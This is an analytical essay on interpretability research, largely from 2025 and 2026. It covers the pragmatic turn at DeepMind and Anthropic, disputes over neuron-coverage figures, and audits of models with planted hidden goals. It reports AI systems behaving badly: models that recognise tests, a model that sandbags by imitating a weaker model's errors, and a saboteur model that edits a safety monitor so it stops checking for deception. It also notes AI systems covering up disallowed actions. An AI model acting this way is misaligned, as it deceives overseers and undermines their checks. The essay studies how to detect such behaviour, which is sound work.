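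Anthropic does not say whether interpretability passed the test the company had set. Interpretability results can appear in a system card without adding anything that behavioural tests could not supply, but there is separate evidence that they did add something of this kind at least once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool consists of two copies of the model, one trained to describe a sample of internal activity in writing and the other trained to rebuild the activity from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activity.

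The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. A tester who reads only the model's words can't see such a belief directly, so this looks like a meaningful signal in the Roadmap's sense. The researchers also checked their case studies with independent methods, which was sensible because training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activity, not directly for being true.

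On balance, Anthropic seems to have met the interpretability part of the goal in its weak form, but it fell short on the testing that would show how far to trust the assessments. That shortfall matters more for comparing timelines, because reliable detection depends on such testing.

Another goal in the same archive was easier to assess. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could build an internal system that finds jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It compared the two on 24 pairings of a question with a safeguard. The automated system did better on 23 and tied on one, taking 24 to 48 hours where the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete before its January 2027 deadline, which it could do because it had chosen the comparison in advance and could count wins.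 The interpretability goal had no such comparison, so an outsider cannot tell whether "moderate confidence" was too high, too low or about right.

Anthropic says it retired the alignment goal to reflect on which goals are most effective. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, it says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. Outsiders have little way of telling whether it retired this goal for the stated reason or because it couldn't carry it out. As of the October revision, the Roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment, although Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

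### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The teams doing the research have meanwhile changed their goals. In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would now pick problems on the critical path to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and measure progress by results on concrete tasks.

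Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already partly given up the older hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he suggested that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be enough to help people muddle through, if other techniques filled the gaps. Read literally, that would mean detecting a given concept at a given moment about 81 per cent of the time. This is one of the few numbers anyone has given for how much understanding would be enough, but Nanda did not say when researchers might reach it.

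In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda said that two experiences had influenced him. The first was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misalignment in some of Anthropic's tests, which looked wonderful until the researchers realised that it knew when it was being tested. They took the model's internal activity on a prompt saying it was being tested and subtracted its activity on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user. This gave them a direction that roughly represented "I am being tested". When they removed that direction, the model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, and they could measure its behaviour again.

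In its 2024 sketch of an interpretability safety case, Anthropic had envisaged a similar approach using much more complex tools, but in practice a subtraction was enough. Nanda concluded that the field's long effort to understand models almost completely had contributed nothing useful to the result.

The second experience was Nanda's work with his team on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the team tried to improve scores for how faithfully the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, and Nanda doubts that he learned much. The team then asked what the autoencoders were useful for, and found that they helped generate unexpected hypotheses but worked less well than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

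Nanda concluded that researchers can easily fool themselves with insights about a network that are false, or true but useless. So the team now starts from a long-term aim, such as making future models unable to tell that they are in a test, and finds a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that would show whether they've found something true and useful. Nanda also thinks the timing is better now, because current models show the behaviour that people worry about, whereas earlier ones were too weak to notice tests and gave researchers nothing to study.

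Nanda's argument about how to choose research is persuasive, but less of it applies to reliable detection. Anthropic already knew that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested was the problem and needed only a way to suppress it, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know what to suppress. By Nanda's own account, the older tools did best at the open-ended part of the work, where nobody yet knows what to look for.

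Many people outside DeepMind had lost confidence around the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a slump in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and reported different results, and methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real ones. By its account, researchers gave up on finding one technique that would explain everything and went back to trying many.

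### Why Anthropic's team changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. The team had historically focused on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team moved substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey led the study that traced the Dallas circuit, so the change came from people who had succeeded with the older programme about as well as anyone had.

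Eighteen months from the announcement is June 2028. The team now looks that far ahead when it chooses projects, but the figure is not a promise of results, so nobody can score it as a target.

Lindsey points mainly to growing demand for interpretability, whereas Nanda argued mainly that the old approach had produced poor results. Anthropic now needs interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour, to catch it in training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will affect later models. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so black-box monitoring may become less effective. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, a question suited to people who can examine its internals.

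Anthropic's interpretability team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they apply what they learn in training to new situations, and it has started research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, not only in terms of its smallest parts. Anthropic similarly contrasts the team's early work on mapping mechanisms with its current emphasis on applying its methods to real models.

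A near-complete account of how a model works now looks further away, because two of the leading teams have stopped making it their main aim. Their change of direction also affects Amodei's April 2025 bet on the field's trajectory. A team that finds problems without explaining the whole model could perhaps still build the "MRI" for AI that he described, though by a different method.

The effect on reliable detection could go either way. A team that concentrates on catching unspoken misalignment is working on something close to the 2027 goal, and may get there sooner than one that tries to explain everything first. But much of the new work investigates incidents that have already happened. In an example of Nanda's, a model puts a security hole into the code that monitors it. Interpretability researchers could help establish whether the model was confused or trying to escape oversight, which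 would be very valuable. However, even many successful investigations like this wouldn't show how many similar models had gone unnoticed.

### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Some researchers think this is a mistake. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would benefit the world, especially before working out the theories, and they might have done worse science if they had considered only plans that promised useful results within ten years.

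That is a decent argument for somebody to continue the ambitious work, but a weaker one for expecting it to be ready in time. If nobody can say what a line of research will produce, nobody can say whether the results will arrive before 2030, and a developer with a dangerous model can't base a release decision on them.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the pragmatic approach compares white-box methods with black-box methods that take less effort, so work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post cites natural language autoencoders, the tool used on Claude Opus 4.6, as an example that falls short, because a reader can't trace which part of the model's activity produced a description and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. The independent checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer this objection for the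 cases they examined, but not for a monitor that reads millions of descriptions nobody checks.

The most optimistic dissent comes from Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He blames much of the apparent tangle on poor tools and ordinary design flaws in early networks, and thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better" than he had feared. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them.

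He returned to GPT-2 XL, the model in which he had interpreted 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. This makes a positive answer to the Manifold question about GPT-2 look more likely, but it wouldn't settle the question, because knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't fully explain how the network uses it.

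Nanda doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron that responds to pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata says that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, but the Hindustan Times says it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to frontier models.

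His essay has drawn interest at OpenAI, which disbanded the Superalignment team. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

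## How much of a model has been mapped so far

A near-complete account of a model would need very high coverage. Since 2023, researchers have published several percentages that look like measurements of coverage: 1.7 per cent in 2023, about 3 per cent in 2024, a quarter in 2025 and about 90 per cent in October 2026. Each is a percentage of something different, so the rise doesn't show that the work will be finished next year. Other researchers also dispute what the 90 per cent figure means.

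### From image neurons to 30 million features

Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined which images activated single neurons and traced the connections between them. One neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread into several neurons that mostly responded to dogs, which the researchers took as a sign of superposition. Another neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

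*Zoom In* described particular neurons and circuits, so it gave no figure for the whole network. The first well-known percentage came from OpenAI's 2023 project, which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A low score could mean either that the neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had described it badly.

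Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The median neuron received an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, meaning that the human rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The autoencoder's features were much easier to interpret. The main version had 4,096 features, but the researchers chose that number. When they allowed more, a broad feature often split into several narrower ones, so there was no natural total from which to calculate the share they had found.

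Anthropic applied the same method to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Amodei later wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in the model, and estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 3 per cent figure therefore compares features from a single layer with a guess about the whole model. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but about 65 per cent of them never activated on a sample of ten million words and word fragments. If Amodei was counting that autoencoder's features, the number that worked was closer to 12 million, or 1.2 per cent of his billion.

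The same study included a smaller but more informative test of coverage. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, yet Anthropic found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The researchers could count the boroughs without features because they had a complete list of what the model knew, but nobody has such a list for the concepts that matter most to safety.

Anthropic also showed that at least some of the features affected the model's behaviour. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged that mapping what a model represents did not explain all of its computations. A list of features is useful, but researchers also need to know how the features work together.

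### From parts to answers

Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas study, addressed that gap by explaining individual answers, so the 2025 figure of about a quarter is a share of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, kept them short, and counted a success when the result gave them satisfying insight. They also warned that even their successful studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For prompts picked at random from a day's conversations with Claude, the success rate would presumably have been lower, and the share of the computation explained lower still.

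The explanations were much better than a label on a neuron, though, because the researchers had tested them by intervening in the original model. Few other results in the record meet that standard. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has since applied the method to a mechanism that was already understood. That is a sensible way to validate the method, but it adds little to how much of a model has been mapped.

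Natural language autoencoders, the tool Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, produce a written description of the model's activity at one moment, not a map of the model. If 80 per cent of the variation in activity could be rebuilt from such a description, the description would contain most of the information present at that moment, but it would not explain how the model had arrived there or what it would do next.

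Other recent experiments also focus on particular moments. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes one in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time, and watched the activity in its layers. Work like this could be very useful for investigating a suspicious answer, but it adds no percentage to the series because the researchers aren't trying to list everything the model contains.

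### Cammarata's case that networks are "already clean"

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata returned to single neurons. Much of the evidence he attacked was his own, because he had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project on GPT-2.

Cammarata began with the cat-and-car neuron. After thousands of hours with the model, he spent a few seconds asking what all the images might have in common and saw that it was a V shape, found in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds two less obvious triggers, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

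Cammarata also reconsidered the car signal that spread into dog neurons. If the network had been storing the car there, some later neuron should have read the combination and recovered it. He now says no later neuron does this. This was the only such circuit he and Olah had published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

His alternative to superposition is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones as training continues, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these, though they might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

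Under superposition, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is close to arbitrary, so researchers have to separate the concepts before interpreting the neuron. If recursive generalisation explains most mixed neurons, they can skip that step and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If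 a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

This experiment tests the cause of the mess, and it should shift opinion about image models. It also suggests that developers could make some networks easier to understand by designing them differently. But InceptionV1 classifies images, a far simpler task than carrying on a conversation or writing software.

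### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The 90 per cent figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He says they found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

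A neuron in a model of this type can have a positive or a negative output, and a pole appears to be one of those two directions. If a neuron's output is positive for boats and negative for French verbs, it can be counted as one neuron that responds to two unrelated things or as two poles that each respond to one.

The auditors judge a pole by checking whether the texts that activate it fit a single function. The result depends on how many weak activations they include. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. These weak activations add related functions, though Cammarata says they seldom make a neuron unintelligible. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates from fairly small samples that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary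 mixtures.

The audit tool can also make a neuron look more arbitrary than it is. It used only the text before an activation as context, so it recorded some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity as unrelated when the neuron was predicting the word "boat". In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses in an encoded format and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

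Cammarata warns readers not to treat the 90 per cent as precise. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number, and he is more interested in why things share a neuron. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on what would follow if he is right, quotes him as saying that he now thinks of neurons as "control flow". Neurons often let some signals through to a region of the network and keep others out, so asking which single object a neuron stands for may be the wrong question.

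That is a good point, but it weakens the audit as evidence of understanding. If a neuron's main function is to control what happens next, an auditor who knows which texts activate it still has to learn what effect it has.

### How other researchers replied

In his review of the debate, Mowshowitz quotes one observer's impression that OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers thought it was fine. Mowshowitz himself considers it good work that some people oversold, and he cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

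Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He replied to Cammarata that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its example neurons still look to him as if they have more than one. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

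Hilton's figure is about nine thousand times smaller than Cammarata's, but both can be right. A researcher might know roughly what activates 90% of a model's neurons and still be able to explain almost none of its behaviour. It isn't clear how Hilton arrived at his figure, which is probably best read as a judgement about how little anyone can explain from start to finish.

Nanda's objection about loose definitions is central to the dispute. *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until you learn that Italy manufactures or grows all of them. The example is meant to show that a neuron with a coherent pattern can look like a jumble, but it also shows how easily a clever person or AI model can find something that any six items have in common. Italy also makes shoes, wine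 and helicopters, and if the neuron doesn't respond to those, the explanation is wrong.

An explanation therefore has to predict cases that its author has not seen. The V-shape explanation does this fairly well. It implies that the neuron should respond to pointed things other than cats and cars but not to round things, and Cammarata reports that both predictions hold. For Qwen3-32B, the equivalent would be to describe each pole in writing, have someone else use the description to predict the pole's activity on new text, and publish the scores. OpenAI's 2023 project did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Its explanations were poor, but the scores let readers see exactly what the 1.7 per cent figure meant.

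There is also evidence for superposition that the essay does not refute. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by looking at single neurons. These filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoder also split some neurons with mixed meanings into parts with clearer ones. If single neurons represented all of the model's features, studying them should have already revealed the missing detectors.

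Language models have to overlap concepts in at least one place. They represent tens of thousands of words and word fragments in a space with only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot give each one a direction entirely separate from the rest. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of open models with up to about 70 billion weights. They found that the models represent all of these words and fragments, including rare ones, with slight overlap, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. This overlap, called superposition, occurs in the space that layers use to pass information to one another. Cammarata's neurons sit inside the layers, so they could still be free of it.

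Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Combinations are hard to check because a network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, but an auditor who has labelled every neuron separately still has to find the ones that do.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

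| Date | Model | Unit | Figure | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 5,203 of 307,200 (1.7%) | An explanation captured over half the variation in activity |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | Features | Over 30 million of perhaps a billion (3%) | The autoencoder produced the feature |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Short prompts | About a quarter | Researchers found the insight satisfying |
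| October 2026 | Retrained InceptionV1, last layer | Neurons | 99–100% | The neuron was easy to interpret |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% | The pole had one main job |
| October 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | About 70% | The neuron had one main meaning |

GPT-2 XL is the only model that appears twice. Its weights have not changed since OpenAI finished training it in 2019, so the rise from 1.7 to about 70 per cent must come from better tools, a looser definition of success, or both. Sampling error is too small to explain the rise, since the margin for 500 randomly chosen neurons is only about four percentage points either way.

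Researchers could find out how much the tools and the change in scoring method each contributed by scoring the new explanations of those 500 neurons with the 2023 method, which measures how well an explanation predicts activity. If half of them passed the old threshold, most of the apparent progress would have come from the tools. If only 5 per cent passed, most of it would have come from the change in scoring method. I would not be surprised by a result in between.

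Automatic scoring can also give good results for models that have learned nothing. When researchers ran sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the usual overall scores, including automatic ratings of how well the features could be explained, were often about as good as for trained models. One possible reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network produces much the same pattern each time it processes the word "Dallas", and an autoencoder can pick out that pattern as a "Dallas feature".

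Some features in the trained models had clearly come from learning, but the models that had them could not be identified from their overall scores. Any audit of neurons needs the same control, a copy of the model with random weights. If a judge rated 90 per cent of poles in the trained Qwen3-32B as having one main job, but only 15 per cent in the random copy, the audit would be picking up something the model had learned. If the random copy scored 70 per cent, the trained model's 90 per cent would be much weaker evidence of learning.

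Even when labels for individual neurons are usually right, researchers still need to test the mechanism those neurons form. If each label in a circuit of ten neurons has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. For a circuit of thirty, it is about 4 per cent. Real errors would not be independent, and researchers could correct some of them by testing the circuit, but that testing is the slow part of the work.

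### How fast the work is going, and how far it has to go

Estimating a rate of progress requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and the record contains no such pair for any language model. For example, nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count of explained prompts on a later model, so it is unknown whether the explained share has risen from a quarter.

Labelling neurons has become faster. In 2023, GPT-4 could produce an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but nearly all were bad. AI agents can now look up a neuron's activations, decode a web address, translate Bengali and revise their first guess. If that works as well as Cammarata thinks, a rough label for almost every neuron in a large model is a realistic goal for the next few years, perhaps sooner.

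He also expects the later stages to go faster. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where each answer constrains the ones around it. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the parts related to something vague such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller pieces. His most hopeful conclusion is that this approach might be most of what the field needs, though he calls this "highly speculative".

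The argument that understanding of a model compounds, as it does in a crossword, is attractive and testable. If it is right, the hundred-thousandth neuron should take less work to explain than the thousandth, and the explanation should be more accurate. Crossword solvers can also check whether an answer fits the grid, whereas researchers get that kind of confirmation only by intervening in the model and seeing whether it behaves as they predicted.

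Work on InceptionV1, a small image model designed in 2014, suggests a slower pace. Cammarata calls his retrained version the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He reached that point six years after *Zoom In*, and only after changing the model's architecture. Developers replace their leading language models within months. Better tools should shorten the delay considerably, but they would have to cut it from years to weeks to provide a near-complete account before a release decision.

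In a network with a million neurons, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons. To argue that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, an assessor would have to show that none of these neurons matters, and then account for combinations of the labelled neurons. Olah has suggested that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata's results are a reason to think there is less of it than researchers feared, at least at the level of single neurons.

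Nobody has published the share of a current frontier model's behaviour that researchers can trace to mechanisms they have tested, and a near-complete account would depend on that figure. The closest figure is the quarter of short prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of the computation behind even those answers remained unexplained. On this evidence, a near-complete account is still a long way off, even if almost every neuron turns out to have a sensible label.

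## Controlled tests of whether interpretability finds problems

An auditor can find a flaw in a model without mapping all of it, so detection could be reliable even if interpretability methods explain only a small part of the model. The best evidence on detection comes from audits of models with deliberately planted flaws.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known planted-flaw audit in 2025. They used the model that favored chocolate recipes, whose hidden goal was to please automated graders. They had planted that goal by fine-tuning the model (training a finished model further) on specially written documents. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the goal, as Sheshadri and colleagues report.

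Nanda told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that only some teams could use a sparse autoencoder. A team with access to one won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. Amodei also says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

This is evidence that white-box methods can help people find a model's hidden goal. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and no team can repeat the test, because it would already know the answer.

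Researchers can repeat the game with AI agents as often as they like, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. They had developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

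Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. Outside auditors usually have neither, and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that they generally get only black-box access to unreleased models.

A different agent, which only held conversations, found seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic had planted in other models. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

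### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked the narrower question of whether a sparse autoencoder is better than a plain probe at finding something an auditor already knows to look for.

They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained each detector on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, then tested it on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks it had not seen. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty sentence in capital letters.

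The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The plain probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single feature from the autoencoder did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe once the jailbreaks changed.

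Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new material. They also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. It scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activity, apparently because the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

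Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to conventional ones gave no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

The autoencoder did help once at DeepMind, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its best features for telling harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the 0.999 result, although simpler methods might have caught the mistake too.

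DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on autoencoders after this and similar results. That seems reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that probes can replace an audit. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda warned that people tend to be too impressed by the 99.9 per cent figure. The probe detects harmful intent in the user, not in the model, and attackers have had little chance to try to fool it.

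A probe also detects only what somebody chose in advance to look for, and some newer methods have the same limitation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a technique that brings out a hidden behaviour by briefly training the model on similar examples, so the auditor has to guess the behaviour first. The paper calls the technique a proof of concept and does not establish how often it misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

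### How much an alarm is worth

Reliable detection depends on a test's hit rate, which is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models it flags. A more suspicious auditor catches more flawed models but also flags more sound ones.

Suppose a test finds 90 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. That would be far better than anything researchers have shown for hidden goals. Now use it on 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 is flawed:

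- Of the 100 flawed models, the test flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 sound models, it flags 495.
- It therefore raises 585 alarms, and 90 of them, about 15 per cent, are true.

More than five in six alarms are false, and one in ten flawed models still goes undetected. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a model but not to conclude that it is dangerous. A developer under commercial pressure may also learn to ignore alarms.

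A second test can reduce the number of false alarms. If it has the same two rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, applying it to the 585 flagged models leaves about 106 alarms, of which 81 are true. But the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 flawed models, up from 10 with the first test alone. In practice, two tests' mistakes on the same model are probably related, so the gain would be smaller.

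Alarms are much more likely to be true in an experiment than they would be in use, because experimenters make flaws common. If two in five models are flawed, about 92 per cent of the same test's alarms are true. The Marks audit was an extreme case because its only model was flawed, so nobody could flag a sound model by mistake.

### Blind tests with sound models mixed in

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test set by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but two had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

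A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception, but classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and it said it was confident that the only model fit for deployment was Cedar, which was sandbagging. Cedar's developers had trained it to copy the mistakes of a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked unintentional.

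The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar. The team had trained them on a model's activity when it was told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and Cedar's deception scores were high across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in other models, and the team couldn't tell how far to trust them, so it mostly relied on black-box evidence. Better validation beforehand might have led the team to use the probes more, though Taylor and colleagues think it would have been hard to justify much confidence in them.

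The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden ability, and the team now classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that the same training would have exposed the other sandbagger if there had been time to try it. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a misuse tier, and the result fits Hubinger's view that training can usually draw out a hidden ability.

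An audit at Anthropic went much better, though its target was easier. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly without relying on white-box tools.

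The saboteurs made no particular effort to hide. When a user asked one of them to repair a crashing safety monitor, it changed the code so that the monitor no longer checked for deception. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. Even so, the automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and the agent lost it by averaging over thousands of them.

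Treutlein and colleagues reasonably conclude that their audit would probably detect a model that was openly trying to sabotage the company, but five out of five is too small a sample to establish a detection rate. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true hit rate as low as 37 per cent, as in Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case, and clearing two sound models out of two is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

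### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench gives much firmer numbers because it has 56 models and its investigator tried each of them 16 times with every set of tools. Each model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two strengths of training the model not to confess to it.

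With nothing but an ordinary chat window, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The effect of extra tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How they planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average with white-box tools | Best black-box results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
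| Example conversations | Milder | About 34%, as with chat alone | Modest gains |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

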